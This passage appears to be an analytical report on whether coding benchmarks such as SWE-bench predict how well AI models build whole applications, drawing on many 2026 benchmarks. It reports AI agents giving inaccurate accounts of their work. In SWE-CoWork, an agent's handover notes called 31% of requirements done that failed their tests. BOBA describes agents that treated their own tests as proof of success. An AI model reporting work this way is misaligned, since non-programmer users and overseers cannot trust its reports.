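Data can help settle how closely the ability to patch code is related to the ability to build whole applications. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the standard approach, which is to check that scores on tests of the same ability rise and fall together and that the pattern also distinguishes that ability from others. If models ranked nearly the same on patches and on whole applications, the claim that the abilities are unrelated would be false. But every model could still do poorly on whole applications, just as a class could rank identically in arithmetic and calculus while every student fails calculus.

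### Benchmarks score models, and customers buy platforms

A benchmark and a platform also usually use different agents. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026), a guide to making software for health care, distinguishes a general chatbot, whose users have to work out how to deploy the code themselves, from an integrated platform that takes them from an idea to a published application. Both might run the same model, with the same published score.

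The SWE-bench website has a leaderboard for complete systems of any design and a separate comparison of language models in a common setup.

Claude Opus 4.6's two Terminal-Bench scores, 58.0% in Claude Code and 79.8% in ForgeCode, are the ends of a longer list. Gorinova and colleagues collected nine leaderboard entries for that model, and the only listed difference between them is the harness:

| Harness | Score | Margin of error, in points |
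|---|---|---|
| ForgeCode | 79.8% | 1.6 |
| Capy | 75.3% | 2.4 |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% | 2.6 |
| TongAgents | 71.9% | 2.7 |
| Droid | 69.9% | 2.5 |
| Crux | 66.9% | Not given |
| Mux | 66.5% | 2.5 |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9% | 2.7 |
| Claude Code | 58.0% | 2.9 |

Neighbors in the ranking, such as Capy and Terminus-KIRA, have scores too close to tell apart, but the 21.8-point gap between top and bottom is far larger than chance would produce. Every entry used the same model, so a difference between models can't explain the gap.

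Comparing the entries doesn't cleanly measure harness quality either, because some models let the user choose how much computation to spend on an answer, and the entries don't hold that setting constant. A developer may also have trained a model to use tools in a particular way, so a harness that suits Opus 4.6 might suit a GPT model badly. Gorinova and colleagues also cite an analysis by the company AI21 of more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs, in which the computing resources given to each run changed the results even with the same model and harness. Gorinova's team works at Tessl and has built its own harness, so it has some interest in the conclusion.

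Harnesses already made a large difference in 2024, when OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. The gap seen on Terminal-Bench may not appear in application building, since Terminal-Bench tasks are mostly short jobs at a command line. But a platform has more parts that can vary. Gorinova and colleagues distinguish the agent harness, which helps a model with one task, from the system harness, which turns a large goal into tasks, hands them to agents and checks whether the results are acceptable. Current benchmarks mostly test the agent harness, while a vibe-coding platform has to provide both, along with a database and hosting. A platform might improve the result more by asking the clinic's owner one good question before it builds anything than by using a better model.

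A few benchmarks do test platforms directly. App-Bench, from the data company AfterQuery, includes web-based app builders. *SWE-WebDevBench*, by Saxena, Trivedi and Jyothi, assesses six platforms as if they were software agencies, on how well they understand the business, make architectural decisions and keep the product ready for use.

### Don't large codebases already test architecture?

Defenders of patch benchmarks can reply that fixing a large program requires understanding its design. The agent has to find the part responsible for a problem, and a change in the wrong place can break another part of the program. More than 100 of SWE-bench Pro's tasks required changing over 100 lines. This work takes architectural skill, which very likely helps with new designs too.

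An agent patching a mature project can follow many design decisions that have already been made. If it has to add a permission check, for example, it can find the other permission checks and copy them. In a new application, there is nothing to copy, and the agent's first check may become the pattern for all the rest.

SWE-bench Verified demands much less architectural understanding than SWE-bench Pro. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) report that 87% of its tasks are bug fixes, and that reviewers expected 91% to take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Scale Labs found that 161 of the 500 tasks need only one or two changed lines. Brand and Denain concluded that human engineers would still have to do the system design even if models scored very high. The reply is strongest once an application exists, as when the clinic opens its second site.

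### Is the benchmark at fault, or the people who quote it?

SWE-bench's creators never offered it as a test of app builders. When it released SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI wrote that other evaluations must supplement the benchmark. Two of SWE-bench's original creators, John Yang and Ofir Press, later helped build ProgramBench because fixing issues tests so little design. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, the psychologist Samuel Messick judged validity by the inferences people draw from a score and how they use it, which means the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Raykar (2025), in *What are popular AI coding benchmarks actually measuring?*, attributes part of the problem to the benchmarks' names, which suggest that they measure something broader than they do.

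Some companies do treat a good patch score as evidence that they can build whole applications. Emergent is a vibe-coding platform, and AWS, its cloud provider, says 80% of Emergent's users have never written code. In a launch message on Product Hunt's *Emergent* page, dated October 2025, chief executive Mukund Jha credited the company's team of agents, including one for deployment, with reaching "#1 in the world on the SWE-Bench benchmark". In the next sentence he promised "high-quality, bug-free, shippable apps". His brother and co-founder, Madhav, told AWS that they realized they had built the best coding agent on the market when it took first place on SWE-bench Verified. They then turned it into a product for people who don't program.

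Emergent's SWE-bench score was for its own agent rather than a model alone, but the benchmark did not cover the databases, integrations and testing that the company says it also provides.

Buyers' guides also mix the two kinds of evidence. Morph's *Best Vibe Coding Tools in 2026* (2026) ranks ten products, including Lovable, Bolt and v0, but its chart of SWE-bench Verified scores omits those three. The chart lists Cursor, a code editor, at 0%, although Cursor had not published a score. Morph recommends Lovable for other reasons, such as its built-in database and payments, so the chart contributes little to the ranking. UI Bakery's *AI Benchmark 2026* is more careful, although UI Bakery sells an app builder. It presents patch scores and App-Bench results separately and notes that they have different leaders.

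These examples show that sellers and reviewers use patch scores, but not that customers rely on them. Most clinic owners have probably never heard of SWE-bench. The engineers who choose a platform's models certainly have, so the scores may still influence what the owner gets.

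## Do models with similar SWE-bench scores build applications equally well?

Some models with similar SWE-bench scores in early 2026 clearly did not build applications equally well. MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored within 2.8 percentage points of each other on SWE-bench, but 42.7 points apart in *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on building whole web applications from written descriptions. However, the paper gives no correlation between the two benchmarks across all its models, and a single pair proves little when 16 models give 120 pairs to choose from.

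### Whole applications, graded by clicking

Vals AI built Vibe Code Bench with a researcher at MIT, and it contains descriptions of 100 web applications. Of these applications, 24 are for personal use, such as a habit tracker; 45 are products someone might build to start a business, such as a site for reserving parking; and 31 are internal company tools, such as one for approving purchase requests. The company tools often have several user roles, and 28 of the 100 applications need payments, email or both. GPT-5 drafted the descriptions and tests. Two product managers then edited them so that every tested feature either appears in the description or clearly follows from it.

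Vals gives every model the same harness, a terminal, a browser, database, payment and email services, and up to five hours per application. A browser agent then carries out the test plans, which Vals calls workflows, on the finished application. There are 964 workflows, between 6 and 23 per application. For the physiotherapy clinic, a workflow might be to sign up as a patient, book an appointment for Tuesday at ten, pay the deposit, cancel, and check that the slot is free again.

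A plan passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed. The average plan has about 11 steps, so it can pass with one failed step but not two. An application's score is the share of its plans that pass, and a model's score is its average over the 50 applications in the test set. If an application never starts, all its plans fail.

The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 61.8%. The table shows where Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 differed.

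| Applications in the test set | Claude Opus 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 | Average of 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 57.6% | 14.9% | 29.5% |
| Personal (12) | 56.6% | 30.8% | 43.0% |
| For starting a business (22) | 63.1% | 14.6% | 29.9% |
| Company tools (16) | 50.7% | 3.2% | 18.6% |
| No payments or email (37) | 63.6% | 18.7% | 34.2% |
| Both payments and email (7) | 41.6% | 4.2% | 13.5% |

MiniMax M2.5 could build some habit trackers, but it did very poorly on company tools, which are the closest match to the clinic's system. Opus 4.6 scored only six points lower on company tools than on personal applications. Both models did worse on applications involving payments and email, although seven applications are too few to estimate how much worse.

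The comparison was somewhat unfair to MiniMax M2.5, which could use the browser but couldn't see the pages as images. To test how much this mattered, Tran and colleagues turned off vision for three stronger models on 20 applications. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro got worse, Opus 4.6 hardly changed, and all three still beat the open-weight models. The lack of vision therefore explains at most part of the gap.

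### Do better builders test their own work?

Models that used the browser more while building tended to score higher. The correlation across the 16 models was 0.72, and it stayed at 0.72 after Tran and colleagues controlled for how long each model worked. The number of file edits barely correlated with score (0.09). GPT-5.2, for example, used the browser 26.4 times per application and scored 53.5%, while GPT-5.2-Codex, a version specialized for programming, used it 9.4 times and scored 37.9%.

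This doesn't prove that telling a model to test more would improve its applications, since stronger models may be more inclined to test. *Partial Routing* (2026) found that more browser testing did not always come with a higher score. On another set of 15 applications, one lead model scored 74.3 alone and up to 88.1 when it followed guidance about handing parts of the work to other models. The best arrangement tested in a browser in only one of 15 builds, while another that did so in nine builds scored 87.9. The lead model still spent many of its steps checking work by other means, so checking the work may matter more than using a browser to do it.

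### The gap nine months later

Both companies have since released much better models. On 3 December 2026, Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first with 83.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 80.9% and Gemini 4 Neon with 80.2%. MiniMax-M4 was tenth of 53 models with 76.4%. It trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by two points, whereas the gap between the two product lines had been 42.7 points in March.

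These scores are not directly comparable with those from March. Since 23 November, a plan has passed only if every step succeeds, and a second model reviews each failure to check that the application, not the browser agent, was at fault. When Vals applied the new rules to applications that the models had already built, all the scores fell. The improvement since March is therefore probably larger than the difference in scores.

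The top 20 models now score within about 12 points of each other. Small differences in rank may mean little, because applications varied so much in difficulty that the leading models' averages in March had standard errors of four to five points. Differences in cost are clearer. Fable 5.2 cost $22.13 per application, while GPT-6.2 Sol cost $3.23 and scored four points lower. A platform that builds a million projects a week might well prefer the cheaper model.

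### Adding to one's own code

In *ViBench*, from May 2026, researchers at Replit, Carnegie Mellon University and the investment firm Georgian tested nine models, including more than one open-weight model, on 15 applications. According to Georgian's *Vibe Check*, the researchers based the application descriptions on anonymized versions of applications that Replit's users had already made, and gave no technical instructions. Georgian has invested in Replit, so both companies have an interest in showing that building applications is a distinct skill.

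The scoring is stricter than in Vibe Code Bench because Pass@1 counts only applications that are fully correct on the first attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 46% and GPT-5.2 reached 42%. None of the four open-weight models got above 12%, although such models were competitive on SWE-bench. Up to 40% of an open-weight model's builds failed completely.

ViBench also tests how well models add a feature to an existing application. This was easier than building from nothing when the researchers supplied a sound codebase. But seven of the nine models did worse when they started from code they had written themselves, and complete failures rose sharply. SWE-bench never tests whether models can extend their own code, which a platform has to do whenever an owner asks for a change, such as the clinic's second site.

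Models also do worse at ordinary bug fixes when they build on their own earlier work. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites ChainSWE, a benchmark that arranges 304 issues from 54 projects into 100 sequences. Models fixed 58.9% of the bugs when all earlier fixes were correct, but only 36.5% when they had to work on top of their own earlier fixes. In the second setting, nearly half of the failures after the first step (318 of 663) were on bugs that the same systems could fix in a correct codebase, so those failures were not due to the difficulty of the bugs themselves.

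Longer sequences of larger requests are still very hard for models. *Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) describes 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests that would take hours apiece. The agent starts each new request from the code it has already written. In November 2026, the strongest of nine models solved 18.5% of the tasks, and 38 tasks were not solved by any model. Some tasks start from existing open-source code and others from nothing, so the results apply to long projects in general, not only to new applications.

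### From 98% of the test plans to 65% of the products

*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), Replit's second benchmark, measures whether a model can keep a product working as it grows. Nine models built 17 web products modeled on widely used software. They received 241 requests one after another, about 14 per product. A browser agent judges only the finished product, using 544 test plans, and a build passes only if every plan does. Replit uses the results to choose the models for its own platform.

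The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. None of the open-weight models delivered a fully working product.

The two percentages look inconsistent, but a little arithmetic shows why they aren't. There are 544 plans for 17 products, an average of 32 each. If every plan has a 98% chance of passing and the plans are independent, meaning that one result doesn't affect the chances of another, the chance that all 32 pass is 0.98 multiplied by itself 32 times. That is about 52%. Small changes in the reliability of each plan make a huge difference to the whole product:

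| Chance that each plan passes | Chance that all 32 pass |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

This also helps explain how fast models have improved. Over three releases of one model family, the share of fully working builds on the eight products that Replit has made public rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost of a build fell by more than half. If those products also have about 32 independent plans each, raising the pass rate per plan from 90% to 98% would be enough to produce that rise. The improvement still makes a large difference to the person who wanted the product, who now gets a fully working build about half the time instead of almost never.

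The drop from 98% to 65% does not show that models have a special weakness in long projects. Peng and colleagues warn against this inference with a simpler example. An agent that makes each of four independent repairs with 80% reliability will complete all four only 41% of the time, even if its reliability never declines. If it completed all four only 10% of the time, there would have to be another problem, such as early mistakes that made later repairs harder. To detect such a problem, researchers need to test the agent on each stage separately, from a sound starting point, and compare the completion rate those results predict with the actual one. ViBench 2.0's plans all run on the finished product, so multiplying their pass rates can't distinguish an agent that made one bad decision early from one that made a small slip at the end.

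### Why failures cluster

The best result, 65%, is higher than the 52% expected if plans failed independently. Suppose a model makes 100 products with 32 plans each. If 98% of the 3,200 plans pass, 64 fail. If each failure falls in a different product, only 36 products are perfect. If the failures fall at random, about 52 are perfect, and if they fall in groups of eight, each group in its own product, 92 are. With 65 perfect products, the other 35 would average a little under two failures each.

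That would be mild clustering, and it may not be real. Catasta's figures are the highest in each category, so they could belong to different models. Rounding also matters, since a true pass rate of 98.4% would give about 60% with no clustering. Products also have different numbers of plans, which changes the prediction somewhat.

Vibe Code Bench provides much stronger evidence of clustering. The five best models in March passed about 56% of the plans on average, with nine or ten plans per application. If the plans had passed or failed independently, less than 0.5% of applications would have passed every plan, and about 0.05% would have failed them all. Instead, 8.8% passed every plan and 12.8% failed them all. Part of the reason is that some applications are much harder than others. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 82% of the plans for the easiest group of applications and 13% for the hardest.

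Failures also cluster because plans depend on the same parts of an application. If patients can't sign up for the clinic's application, every plan that begins with a patient signing in will fail, however well the model wrote the calendar. Among the failed plans for applications that started, Tran and colleagues attributed 20.4% to sign-in problems or users who couldn't get the right role. Another 14.8% failed because the application blocked something it should have allowed, most often through badly configured database access rules. Vals also found that weaker models could get stuck on giving the front end the database's address, without which almost nothing works.

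Features also depend on each other. The clinic can't send a reminder for an appointment that its booking page failed to save. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of applications that grow over ten requests, records a dependency between two features whenever the later one can't work without the earlier one. Some of its tests act on the earlier feature and check the effect in the later one, so one broken feature can cause failures in several places.

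For an owner who can't read code, a cluster of failures may be less dangerous than a single failure. A clinic whose patients can't sign in will discover the problem on the first day and ask the platform to fix it. If the only failed plan is the one that checks whether a therapist can open a colleague's notes, the application will seem to work perfectly.

### Is SWE-bench hiding a difference in general ability?

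A good objection is that MiniMax M2.5 may have been weaker than Opus 4.6 at every kind of programming, and SWE-bench may have been too easy or too faulty to show it. Given the faulty tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, the top scores were already close to the maximum a model could honestly reach. Two models near that maximum will have similar scores even if their abilities differ.

A harder patch test can widen the gaps between models' scores. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon scored within 7.1 points of each other on version 1.1 of Cognition's FrontierCode, but their scores spanned 19.2 points on the harder version 2.0.

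Scores can also drop sharply when agents work on existing code. *FeatureBench* tests whether agents can add whole features to existing Python projects, which only about 18% to 22% of SWE-bench tasks involve. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of the tasks on SWE-bench and 11.0% on FeatureBench. Changing existing code is not always easier than building an application. Claude Fable 5.1 solved only 38.8% of Specific Labs' Real-SWE but scored 78.7% on Vibe Code Bench. Such gaps between benchmarks may reflect only how hard each set of tasks is.

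Checking whether the same models rank highest in both kinds of work is a better test of the objection. The table compares five models that both Cognition and Vals AI have tested.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 (patches) | Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1 (applications) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 77.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 75.4% |
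| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 68.5% |

The order is the same except that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon swap places. The correlation is about 0.85, which supports the objection, but with only five models, the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to almost one. SWE-bench Pro is less helpful because there is little overlap in the models tested. R&D World compiled Pro scores for Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in June, but only Fable 5 is on Vals AI's current list.

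Epoch AI also combines benchmark results into a single Capabilities Index, which would make little sense if models that did well on one test did no better than average on others. This is a broader reason to expect that a common ability helps with both patching code and building applications. But combining results this way assumes that one number is a useful summary. It doesn't test whether the two tasks share any ability that isn't also used in, say, mathematics.

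Some results are harder to explain by general ability alone. GPT-5.2-Codex scored almost 16 points lower than GPT-5.2 on Vibe Code Bench, despite its extra training in programming. The most likely reason is that it tested its work less, which is more a habit than a limit on its ability. The 14-point improvement in *Partial Routing* came from changing how one lead model delegated its work. Two models of equal general ability could therefore build applications of very different quality if one has better habits or a better harness.

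Published scores sometimes even rank the same models in opposite orders. In September, Marie noted in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (2026) that developers' own coding results put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6, with Fable 5.1 far behind. But in Vals AI's common harness, Fable 5.1 scores 78.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 scores 61.2%. Marie's explanation is that developers disclose so little about their harnesses, instructions and methods that readers often can't compare their scores. The two kinds of test may also measure different abilities.

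A difference in general ability probably explains much of the gap between MiniMax M2.5 and Opus 4.6 in building applications, but SWE-bench is too saturated to show it. Their SWE-bench scores are therefore a poor guide for a platform choosing between them. An engineer who relied on the 2.8-point difference in scores might have picked the cheaper model and delivered company tools that failed 97% of their tests. A harder patch test might have prevented this mistake, though five models are too few to be confident.

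### How to tell the two explanations apart

Researchers could take models with similar scores on a difficult, well-checked patch test and have them build applications in the same harness. If general ability explains nearly all of the difference in performance between models, these models should build about equally well, apart from chance. If building applications requires other abilities too, some models should do consistently better than others, both on new applications and in repeated runs.

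Researchers could also run the standard check for construct validity. If building applications is a partly separate skill, scores on two application benchmarks should correlate more closely with each other than either does with a patch benchmark. This check would need far more than five models. With 30 independent models, a correlation of 0.85 would have a confidence interval from roughly 0.7 to 0.93, but closely related releases from one company are not independent.

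The correlation also depends on the range of models sampled. If a sample includes both tiny models and the best ones, almost any two tests will correlate strongly, because the tiny models do badly on both. A platform's developers have already ruled out the tiny models and need to know whether patch scores predict how well the top 10 or 20 build applications. The correlation within that group could be much weaker.

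*VibeSWEBench* could help because its 109 tasks include building from scratch, extending features, repairing bugs and working with databases. All the tasks come from two real back-end projects and are graded by ordinary tests. Comparing a model's repair and construction results within this benchmark would avoid some of the differences in subject matter and grading that complicate comparisons between FrontierCode and Vibe Code Bench. However, two projects are a small sample, and neither involves the screens that a clinic's patients would use.

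A training experiment would provide more direct evidence than any correlation. A developer could further train one copy of a model on patch tasks alone and another on building whole applications, then test both copies on both kinds of work. If the copy trained on patches improved just as much at building, the skills would be largely the same. If its score rose on SWE-bench Pro but stayed the same on ViBench 2.0, a platform could infer very little from a rising patch score about the applications its customers would receive.

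## Does the AI work out what the client needs?

Two models that write equally good code can build different applications if one better understands what the client needs. A requirement is something the software must do, or a limit it must stay within. The agent has to notice what the brief leaves out, and either ask about it or make a sensible assumption. It has to resolve conflicts between requirements, as when the client says that only the manager can issue refunds and later asks for automatic refunds. It also has to remember every requirement until delivery, including those the client mentioned only in passing.

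### Five questions for the clinic

The brief for the physiotherapy clinic leaves at least five questions open. The table shows how two invented applications might answer them.

| Question | Application A | Application B |
|---|---|---|
| Does a late cancellation forfeit the deposit? | Yes, within 24 hours of the appointment | No, every patient who cancels gets a refund |
| When does the reminder go out? | 12 hours before the appointment | 48 hours before |
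| What happens to existing bookings if the manager shortens the opening hours? | The application cancels and refunds them | They stay |
| Can patients choose their therapist? | No, they get whoever is free | Yes |
| Can one account cover several patients? | No | Yes, so a parent can book for two children |

Both applications run, fit the brief and would pass a simple test plan that books and cancels an appointment. But in application A, the reminder arrives 12 hours after the free cancellation deadline, which is too late for patients who had forgotten their appointment. The reminder time and the deadline would each be reasonable alone. In application B, patients can cancel five minutes before the appointment and get their deposit back, which defeats much of the purpose of taking one.

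The agent doesn't need to ask the owner about all of this. The reminder time is easy to change later, so a default will do, provided the agent checks it against the cancellation deadline. The question about accounts is more urgent because the answer affects the database design. When a parent books for two children, application A stores both children's notes in one record, and somebody will eventually have to separate them by hand.

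An AI can also ask too many questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of 700 software tasks with missing information, warns that excess questions waste the user's effort and that irrelevant answers can cancel out the benefit of useful ones. One way to find the important questions is to have a model write several programs from the same description and compare how they behave, much as the table does. An earlier system based on this idea asked many unnecessary questions, according to *CONTRA* (2026). That paper proposes a stricter method, which keeps only questions whose answers would change what the program does and decides after each answer whether to ask another. The method worked better than the alternatives with all four agents tested, but the programming problems were far smaller than a booking system.

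### How much a patch task gives away

Snorkel AI illustrates the difference on the Senior SWE-Bench website by showing a SWE-bench Pro task beside a realistic request written as a chat message to a coding agent. The Pro task has 6,008 characters and about 39 code symbols, such as function and file names, while the chat message has 639 characters and no code symbols.

The Pro task is to make Google Books a backup source of book details for Open Library, an online catalogue. The task description specifies exactly when the program may query Google Books. If Google returns two books for one ISBN, the program must log a warning and skip them, and it must add new identifiers to a record without replacing the old ones. The description also lists the new functions, with each one's file, inputs and outputs.

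A clinic brief with this much detail would set the cancellation deadline, name the function that calculates the refund and specify where to put it. The actual brief describes a whole application in 288 characters.

Senior SWE-Bench can leave out the function names because its "validation agent", an AI that follows an expert's instructions, writes tests to suit whatever the coding agent built. The expert still has to know the right behavior in advance, but the coding agent no longer receives a written description of it.

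### What happens when agents have to ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) measured how much worse agents do when a patch task is vague, and how much they can recover by asking questions. GPT-4o shortened the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, removing details such as error messages and code snippets. Six models then worked under three conditions: with the full issue, with only the short version, and with the short version plus a simulated user who had the full issue. The simulated user, also GPT-4o, answered only from the full issue and said it didn't have the information when the issue didn't contain it.

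Asking questions improved success rates by up to 74% over the short version alone. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered the most, reaching 89% of the success rate it had with the full issue, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. However, the researchers got these results by requiring the models to ask. Without an instruction to ask, the models started work immediately. When the researchers encouraged questions but did not require them, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were good at telling vague issues from complete ones, with accuracies of 89% and 84%.

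Models that were good at patching code were not always good at asking questions. Qwen 3 Coder performed about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench, but it needed stronger prompting before it would ask anything. When the simulated user told it which files to change, it still searched for them. Claude Haiku 3.5 was a weaker programmer than Sonnet 3.5 but made about equally good use of the answers. All six models tested are now old, and six is too few to establish a pattern.

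Ambig-SWE probably understates the problem for new applications. Claude Sonnet 4 compensated for some of the missing details by exploring the codebase and trying several solutions. That can work for a bug, because the agent can study the faulty code, but an agent building the clinic's application from scratch has no existing code in which to find the deposit policy.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on work much closer to what platforms do. Its 100 tasks come from real software jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and each client had paid at least $4,000. Several of the researchers work for Upwork. The agent starts with an incomplete request and can ask a simulated client any number of questions, while another AI checks the client's replies for accuracy. Once the agent starts building, it gets no more answers. A task counts as solved only if the software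 passes every acceptance test.

GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models, solving 67% of the tasks, and GLM-5.3 Flash did worst with 39%. For two of the weaker models, Li and colleagues also varied how much the agent could find out:

| Model | No questions allowed | After asking the client | All requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

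Missing information made a bigger difference to these models than anything else. The first column somewhat exaggerates the effect, because some of the missing details are technical ones that the tests rely on, such as how to start the program and how to format its output. An agent could guess sensibly about these and still fail. But the other two columns show that the agents failed to find out a lot even when a patient, accurate client was ready to answer and they had been told to ask. Lovable's default mode, by contrast, starts by writing code.

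Li and colleagues separately quizzed each agent on what the client wanted, with about five questions per task. When an agent answered correctly, its software passed the matching tests 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 34% to 68% after a wrong answer. Understanding a requirement therefore helps a lot, but for 6% to 8% of all requirements, the agent explained the right behavior and then failed to build it. For example, an agent might correctly explain which cancellations earn a refund but write software that refunds the wrong ones.

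Models with better quiz scores also tended to solve more tasks, with a correlation of 0.89. This is some evidence that one general ability underlies both understanding and building. But part of the correlation arises because both scores depend on the same conversation with the client, so an agent that asks poor questions will do badly on both.

### Requirements that go missing between the question and the delivery

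In SWE-Clar, one client knows everything, but in real organizations that knowledge is usually spread across several people. At the clinic, the receptionist may know what happens when patients don't turn up, while the therapists may know how they hand over notes when somebody goes on leave.

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), published in November, tests whether agents can gather requirements from many people and deliver work that meets them. It has 101 assignments in 101 real codebases, covering 11 programming languages and 12 kinds of application. Each assignment puts the agent in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, who have different responsibilities and know different things. The agent has to find the requirements, reconcile conflicting evidence and make the changes, which hidden tests then check.

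*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the study, describes the conditions in more detail. The agent gets an introduction of about 200 words and has eight hours. The important requirements are spread across six colleagues on average, and the agent also has documents, old chats and a project board to search. The official solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files. At the end, the agent writes a handover note saying what it has done.

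| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving, the best of the other nine | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

The two leaders also ranked highest among the five models with scores on both FrontierCode 2.0 and Vibe Code Bench, so patch scores did identify the best models in this group. But those scores did not show that the two models would leave more than 90% of their assignments unfinished.

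The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving all the requirements at the start. Both passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests, which took Astra to nearly 79%, but neither completed any additional assignments. Having the requirements evidently brought many assignments closer to completion, but something else still kept the models from completing them. There were so few completions that chance could have hidden a small increase, but not one in proportion to the extra tests passed.

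This looks inconsistent with SWE-Clar, where supplying the requirements raised complete success by 26 and 32 points. Job size is a likely explanation. A SWE-Clar task has about five requirements, so a model that builds each of them reliably will often get all five right once it knows what they are. In a job with 60 files, much more can go wrong after the agent knows what to do. The clinic's first version is probably closer in size to a SWE-Clar task, which makes asking the owner good questions especially valuable. As the application grows, implementing the answers correctly may matter more.

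Xuan found that, on average, Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason was poor follow-up, as Cornelißen reports that when a colleague asked it to wait, Opus never came back to the question in 153 of 450 cases. On average, DeepSeek V4 Pro sent no messages and learned about 2% of what its colleagues knew.

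Opus also failed to correctly implement some requirements it had already discovered. These accounted for 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could link to a requirement. In 49 runs, it stopped before finishing the assignment. Its handover notes were unreliable, because 255 of the 826 requirements it reported as done (31%) failed their tests.

A programmer who receives such a note can run the tests. The clinic's owner can rely on little except the agent's word and what is visible on screen. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of agents handling 20 requests in a row, offers an explanation for the false reports. The agents tested their code against their own idea of the task and treated a passing result as proof that they had done what the user asked. In 49% to 62% of the sequences with a failure, depending on the model, the first failure was a missed request.

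SWE-CoWork has limits. Another language model plays all 26 colleagues, and real colleagues might volunteer more information or answer less clearly. The detailed analysis covers only Claude Opus 5.5, and an AI classified its behavior. But a second benchmark produced a similar result. In *Take It From Here* (2026), agents take over existing projects whose requirements changed during earlier conversations. None of the six systems tested could write a fully correct list of the current requirements, and some updates dropped old constraints that still applied. Supplying the correct list raised the rate of complete delivery only from 4.95% to 8.11%. Platforms may lose requirements even earlier, since Saxena and colleagues found that they tend to reduce rich requirements to simple plans.

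The best models can, however, keep track of many obligations. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), from December, simulates a nine-hour working day in an office with 15 colleagues, a company handbook and a project that the agent can't finish without other people's help. The agent succeeds only if it meets every obligation and does nothing forbidden. Claude Fable 5.2 did this on 69.6% of the days, but 13 of the 18 models did so on fewer than 20%. Following up with people and remembering what they said are much the same in office work and programming, so the follow-up failures in SWE-CoWork may be among the first to disappear as platforms adopt stronger models.

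### Can't the user just ask again?

Platform users can try the application and ask for changes, so a test that supplies one brief and grades the first result may understate what they eventually get.

Records of real work support this objection. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, reconstructed tasks from developers' conversations with coding agents. In 87.6% of the tasks, the developer had added, clarified or revised requirements after the opening message. However, Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, found that only a third of 4,782 sessions by software engineers using JetBrains programming tools contained three or more messages from the user. Customers of vibe-coding platforms probably send more corrections than these engineers, since most customers can't fix the code themselves.

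In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the extra messages help. They gave 12 models 61 tasks in existing codebases, under three conditions. The agent received all the requirements at the start, received them in stages, or received them in stages with up to two reports per stage on what didn't work. The requirements and final tests were the same in all three conditions.

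| Model | Everything at the start | In stages | In stages, with corrections | Corrections per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% | 2.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 54.1% | 70.5% | 1.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% | 2.8 |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% | 4.0 |
| All 12 models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% | 2.4 |

The objection is right about the size of the effect. On average, the models' completion rate was 24 points higher when they worked in stages with corrections than when they were given everything at the start. Kimi K3, which had been 20 points behind GPT-6 Astra, almost caught up. A single-shot test can therefore mislead a platform about both how good the result will be and which model would serve its users best.

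Splitting work into steps doesn't always help. When Titov did this with 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks, the cost roughly doubled and the success rate showed no stable change. In Feng's experiment, each new request left out what the agent already had working, so it also told the agent what was still missing. That may explain part of the difference.

Corrections often failed too. When an agent got a stage wrong, two corrections got everything requested so far working in only 15.4% of cases. Even when an agent fixed the reported fault, another stated requirement was still unmet 20.9% of the time. Later requests can also damage earlier work. *VibeSWEBench* includes the corrections that people actually wrote when an agent went wrong. The best system tested, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, scored 36.11% on repairing bugs and 2.56% on building from scratch. Stronger models have come out since.

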